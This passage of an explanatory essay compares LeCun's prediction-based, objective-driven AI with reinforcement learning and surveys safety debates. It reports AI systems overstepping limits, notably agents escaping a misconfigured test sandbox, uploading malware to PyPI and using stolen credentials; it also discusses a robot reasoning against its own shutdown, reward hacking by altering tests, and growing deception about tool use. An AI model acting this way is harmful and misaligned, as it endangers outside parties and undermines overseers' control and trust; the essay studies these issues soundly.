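LeCun's position would be easier to defend if RL only brought out abilities that pretraining had already produced. There is good evidence that RL depends on those abilities. *DeepSeek-R1* explains its results partly by the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining data, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to select and improve. Rush reports that better pretraining improved the results of RL in Composer 2. Lambert says this kind of training only became practical with base models from about 2024 onwards.

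But an improvement in reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish 37% of the time. Nobody could use the first model for the task, even if its rare successes count as having the ability. Lambert lists whether RL discovers new capabilities as an open question.

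Some models can reason well without any RL of their own. Lambert's example is OpenThinker3-7B, which learned through supervised training on 1.2 million examples. The solutions in those examples came from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model that had itself gone through RL. OpenThinker3-7B therefore does not show that the whole process, including the training of QwQ-32B, could have worked without RL.

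LeCun has not changed his mind. In December 2025 he said that new tweaks to RL would never lead to superintelligence. According to Leiphone, he said at the ECCV conference in September 2026 that training on text alone could not reach human-level intelligence, however well models scored on mathematics and coding. He defined intelligence as the ability to deal with new situations, and said that succeeding at tasks one has trained for is a matter of following recipes.

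If a model proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, it would be hard to say the model had followed a recipe, because nobody had a proof to train it on. LeCun could still reply that it had trained heavily on mathematics in general, and we couldn't tell from the proof alone how much RL had contributed. I think the evidence is against treating RL as dispensable for language models. LeCun's remaining argument is that success in mathematics and code won't carry over to the physical world.

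### Planning with robots

Researchers at Meta tested his alternative on real robot arms in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained an encoder on a large collection of videos, froze it, and then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, which included failures and had no rewards or task labels. To plan a movement, the system predicts the representation that would result and measures how far that is from the representation of a goal photograph.

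The researchers ran ten trials of each task in each of two laboratories, neither of which appeared in the training data. They compared the planner with Octo, a model that imitates recorded actions. These are the averages for the two laboratories:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
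| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The planner did well for a system with so little robot data, but the percentages are rough. It succeeded more often at picking up and placing the cup than at grasping it, probably because there were few trials and because it had extra help with placing. For that task, people did part of the planning by supplying photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

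The second comparison, in one of the laboratories, was with Cosmos, a video generator. The V-JEPA 2 planner took 16 seconds to choose each action and placed the cup in eight trials out of ten. Cosmos took four minutes per action, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates, and it never placed the cup. This supports LeCun's preference for predicting representations, although the models also differed in size and training data. Neither comparison involved RL, so the trials can't show whether planning is better than RL.

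Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, including LeCun, made a more direct comparison in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025). They trained six methods on 23 sets of recordings of a dot moving through rooms and mazes. One method planned with a JEPA. The others learned a policy, a rule that turns each situation directly into an action, mostly by offline RL, which uses recordings instead of new trials.

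RL did better when good data were plentiful. With 3 million recorded steps, the planner reached its goal in 80% of tests, while the best RL method, HILP, reached it every time. When the recordings never showed the dot passing through the door between two rooms, HILP still succeeded every time. The planner succeeded in only 34% of tests, though that beat the other four methods.

Planning did better with little data and in unfamiliar places. After training on only five mazes, the planner was the only method that reliably solved new ones. The researchers could also make it run away from a pursuer by reversing the sign of its objective function, with no further training, which is the flexibility LeCun promises. But planning took about 100 times as long to evaluate as the other methods, and moving a dot through a maze is much simpler than controlling a robot in a kitchen.

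Later work points to a more specific weakness. These planners choose actions by distance in the representation, which helps only if a short distance means that the goal is actually close. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that planning in a learned representation can produce exactly the same plans as planning with the true state of the world. Their proof assumes that the hidden variables are independent and follow bell curves, that training has recovered them up to a rotation, and that rotations leave the costs unchanged. Many important facts don't fit those assumptions. For example, whether a cup is upright or tipped over has only two possible values, so it can't follow a bell curve.

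In *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026), planners did have trouble with cups, and they failed more often as the goal moved further away. When it was 40 steps away, they failed in 38–52% of trials on a task with a cup and 41–76% on one with a cliff. With all three of the tested methods for preventing collapse, including the Gaussian regularizer that LeCun now favours, the representation mixed tipped cups with upright ones, so a planner could treat a spilled cup as close to its goal.

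This is the second failure LeCun described to Fridman, in which the objective doesn't measure what people want. He said RL could help correct it. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) also warns that the planning cost may not reflect how close an outcome is to the goal. The researchers changed the representation itself, and their planner succeeded more often than LeWorldModel at both moving objects and navigating.

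## Does less reinforcement learning remove the danger of reward-driven AI?

Many researchers who worry about losing control of AI start from the way reward-driven systems work. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers will make AI systems very capable by optimizing them for a reward.
2. The reward will only roughly match what people want.
3. For almost any goal, it helps to have more power and to avoid shutdown.
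4. People may not manage to correct such a system in time.

If all four are true, a capable system could pursue the wrong goal and resist attempts to change it.

LeCun's cake analogy is relevant to the premise about optimizing for a reward, because a machine that gets most of its knowledge from prediction doesn't need reward to drive most of its learning. LeCun doesn't make this connection himself. His January 2017 slides present the cake and a proposal for safe AI separately, and his stated reason for minimizing RL is the number of trials it takes. The inference that less RL means less danger is also weak, because even a little reward can determine how a system uses what it knows, as in the earlier chess example.

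### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun bases his own case for safety on the system's objective. In the 2017 slides, he proposed an objective with two parts. One is a permanent "safeguard", which he compared to an instinct, and the other is trainable and estimates what the system's human trainers value. He added that "for once" he was agreeing with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about badly chosen objectives.

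The trainable part learns to distinguish the trainers' actions from the system's own, and gives the system's actions a higher cost. The system then changes its behaviour to lower that cost, which makes it act more like the trainers. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. It should work best in situations the trainers have faced, and it offers much less guidance about actions no human has taken.

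LeCun now calls his approach objective-driven AI, in which a planner optimizes a task objective subject to built-in constraints, or guardrails. In December 2025 he said such a system is safe "by construction", and he gave guardrails as his answer to Russell's best-known example, a robot that resists shutdown so it can fetch coffee.

LeCun contrasts this with LLMs, which learn good behaviour from examples. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, excerpts from their 2024 conversation, he says that anyone can make an LLM fail by finding a prompt unlike those it was trained on. A planner would instead check its guardrails every time it chose an action. His examples of guardrails were to obey humans, but not if that would hurt other people.

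Checking every action is an advantage, but "by construction" guarantees only that the check takes place. Someone still has to choose the right guardrails. LeCun told Fridman that this was "not a simple problem" and that no mathematical proof would settle it. He expects engineers to improve the guardrails by correcting mistakes, as they did with jet engines over decades.

### The coffee robot

Russell's example illustrates instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. He and LeCun argued about it on Facebook in 2019, after LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote that intelligence does not in itself create a drive to dominate. The Next Web (2019) covered the argument in October, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

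Russell's point is mathematical and doesn't assume that the robot has a survival instinct. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching the coffee, and there is a 1% chance someone will switch it off first. Its expected reward is 0.99. If it can disable that person by pressing a button, without losing any reward for doing so, then pressing the button raises its expected reward to 1 and is the best plan.

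LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out a safeguard. In this example, any penalty above 0.01 for pressing the button would be enough. He compared Russell's worry to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, when nobody would build such a car.

Russell's calculation is correct for the goal he stated, and LeCun's penalty fixes that goal. But designers may not be able to think of every action that needs a penalty in advance. Zador accidentally gave an example of one they might miss when he suggested that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put a force field around its off switch. A penalty for harming humans would not cover this, but Russell answered that people want to prevent it too.

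LeCun had other answers:

- The robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This works for a single errand, but not for a system with a permanent job, such as running a power grid.
- Developers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas laws can only influence people through punishment.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second AI, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power. Bengio took Russell's view to be that the defensive machine could have a faulty objective too.

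Russell then pointed out that Facebook, LeCun's employer, had given a powerful system the wrong objective by having it maximize clicks. LeCun considered this unremarkable, since the company had changed the objective when problems appeared. He accepted that nobody can predict every effect of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update objectives.

That is close to accepting that rewards will be imperfect. The main disagreement is about whether people can correct the mistakes in time. Bengio thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. He also worried that more powerful systems would exploit a faulty objective more easily and do more damage, leaving people less time to react.

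### A planner is still an optimizer

A system that uses planning instead of RL still has an objective, because minimizing a cost is the same as maximizing a reward with the sign reversed. If a planner's world model predicts that someone will switch the planner off before it finishes its task, plans that prevent the shutdown will have a lower cost unless the designers have penalized them. The cost can also fail to match what people want, as when the planners described earlier confused tipped cups with upright ones. The premises about imperfect objectives and the usefulness of power therefore don't depend on RL.

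In 2019, LeCun said that developers optimized existing AI systems in advance, and that the systems then carried out their tasks "with no regards to the objective" and so could not deviate spontaneously. This reasoning counts against his own design, because an objective-driven planner looks for new ways to meet its objective every time it acts. That search makes the planner flexible, but it also makes it more like the machine Russell was worried about.

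Guardrails also depend on the planner's predictions. Suppose a delivery robot finds a person blocking a corridor. The penalty is 1 for pushing past and 3 for waiting, and the designers add 100 times the predicted probability of injury. The true probability of injury from pushing past is 0.2.

| Predicted probability of injury | Cost of pushing past | Cost of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (correct) | 1 + 20 = 21 | 3 | The robot waits |
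| 0.01 (too low) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 | The robot pushes |

An absolute ban on plans with more than a 0.05 probability of injury wouldn't help. The guardrail would work as designed and still allow the plan, because the robot predicts a probability of only 0.01 when the actual probability is 0.2.

Raising the injury penalty to 1,000 would make this robot wait, since pushing would then have a cost of 11. But it would also wait whenever it predicted a probability of injury above 0.002, so it might hardly move in a busy building. A limit on the robot's force near people would be more reliable, because it doesn't depend on predicting injury. Such a limit is harder to think of for a system that gives medical advice or manages a company.

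### Byrnes's objection to the 2022 design

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a more detailed criticism in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun's 2022 paper lays out a plan for a complete intelligent agent with two sources of cost. The intrinsic cost is a fixed module that measures the agent's immediate "discomfort". The critic is a trained network that predicts future discomfort.

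LeCun suggested that the intrinsic cost might include hunger (low battery), pain and curiosity, and social drives such as enjoying human company and finding people's pain unpleasant. Byrnes argues that hunger, pain and curiosity would all encourage the agent to seek control. For example, if an agent predicts that its owners may not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Leaving out hunger would not solve the problem, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives.

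The social drives are meant to balance this, but someone has to turn "people are happy" into code. LeCun's paper doesn't explain how, so Byrnes guesses that people might score video frames from 1 to 10 for signs of joy, praise or pain. A network would learn to predict the scores, and the developers would freeze it inside the cost module. An agent could then get excellent scores by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they praised it constantly.

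Byrnes doesn't claim that the agent would necessarily do this. He worries that both the scoring network and the critic would have to evaluate situations unlike any in their training, while the planner searched for whatever they rated best.

The search makes this worse. Suppose the critic badly underestimates the cost of one plan in a million. A planner that compares 100 plans will almost never encounter such an error, but one that compares 100 million will encounter about 100, and it will tend to choose one of those plans because their estimated costs are so low. Better planning therefore makes the critic's mistakes more dangerous, unless the critic improves as well.

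Bengio had raised a related problem in 2019, when LeCun suggested that one AI could set the objectives for another, much as one network judges another's images in a generative adversarial network. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that training an image generator against a fixed judge makes it keep producing the same kind of output.

LeCun's 2022 paper also weakens one of his answers to Russell. In 2019 he found it reassuring that developers could directly modify a machine's objective. But in the paper he says that the intrinsic cost must not be changed by learning or "external modifications", so that the agent's behaviour doesn't drift. Developers could still correct the critic, but it is the part most likely to misjudge unfamiliar plans.

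One of the researchers who replied to Byrnes pointed out that the cost module would probably read the world model's representations instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the scoring network, but said it could make labelling harder, because people would have to judge representations they couldn't easily interpret. He also asked how a fixed module could keep reading representations that changed as the world model learned.

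Roman Leventov proposed a fuller solution in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). He would add an "Altruism Controller" that tracks how much each plan is driven by social motives and how much by others, such as gaining resources. If the motive to gain resources had an unusually large influence, the agent would reconsider the plan at a higher level. Leventov conceded that the controller could fail or that the agent could tamper with it, but noted that rival approaches had no guarantee either. He also suggested training parts of the critic to check plans against human standards in science and ethics. Byrnes answered that he had no idea what code to write for that, even if it only had to satisfy one person.

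Byrnes's examples fill in details that a few sentences in LeCun's paper leave vague, so they don't prove that objective-driven AI must fail. He thinks a solution probably exists, since people are sometimes kind and their brains must produce that kindness somehow, but he has shown that the paper doesn't contain one. He also describes LeCun's design as a type of RL that uses a model of the world, so in his view it still uses the method LeCun wants to minimize.

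### Reward hacking in current systems

Today's leading models are trained with RL, which sometimes teaches them to get a high reward in ways the designers did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded for passing a set of tests might alter the tests instead of solving the problem.

OpenAI researchers studied whether this habit spreads in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used RL to train a version of o3-mini that cheated on coding tasks, and compared it with a baseline. During training, the cheating model became more deceptive about its use of tools, while the baseline became less so. Yet every model scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment, so the spread was limited. The baseline was also trained with RL, which suggests that the flawed reward did more harm than RL itself.

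In 2026, several AI agents broke into real companies' computer systems during tests. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

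In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude had gained access to outside organizations' systems. In the tests, Claude's task was to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

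Anthropic's explanation was at first similar to LeCun's. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, the company had found a fourth case and revised this view. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

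In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public collection of Python programs, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

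LeCun is right about the sandboxes. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and it found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. But an agent that harms other people in pursuit of its task is what Russell was warning about. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency because it needed to buy a phone number to sign up for an email account, which is a small-scale example of seeking money as a means to an end.

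The incidents are weaker evidence against RL. Anthropic found biased reasoning in records of RL training, but it didn't become more common as training went on. Adding exercises in good behaviour to RL reduced it. The company could not identify a single cause.

LeCun's architecture might help with this failure. In Claude, the same network interprets the evidence and pursues the task. A separate world model that learns only from its prediction errors would be less likely to favour convenient conclusions. But the planner could still exploit the model's ordinary mistakes, as the delivery robot did.

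### Bengio's alternative

Bengio takes the separation further. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin about "Scientist AI", a system he is developing at his nonprofit, LawZero. Like a weather model forecasting rain, it would estimate the probability that a statement is true without having any goals of its own.

Bengio thinks today's models pick up hidden goals from both main stages of their training. They first learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then learn through reinforcement learning to give answers that people rate highly. If he is right, removing reinforcement learning would solve only part of the problem. He proposes training models to predict what is probably true instead of what a person would say next.

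He would first use the predictor as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the predictor would estimate the probability of various kinds of harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the risk was too high. In the corridor example, a good predictor would give 0.2 instead of 0.01, so the ban on plans above 0.05 would block the plan.

LeCun and Bengio both want machines to learn mostly by prediction, but LeCun's would pursue goals without being required to calculate probabilities, while Bengio's would calculate probabilities and have no goals. Bengio's choice has an obvious advantage for guardrails of this kind, because checking an action against a limit on the risk of injury requires a probability of injury. LeCun's planner would have to estimate that probability by the sampling described earlier.

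Bengio says he has mathematical conditions under which a system like his would be very unlikely to cause harm through goals of its own, but at the time of the interview he had not published the proof. The guarantee would not cover people deliberately using the system to cause harm. Training a version to compete with the leading models would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million.

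Bengio also plans to turn the predictor into an agent by using it to predict which actions would probably achieve a user's goal safely. He says the same guarantees can apply to this agent. But choosing the best of many actions brings back the search that worried Byrnes, so the predictor would have to be accurate even about unusual plans, where an error could make the wrong action look safest.
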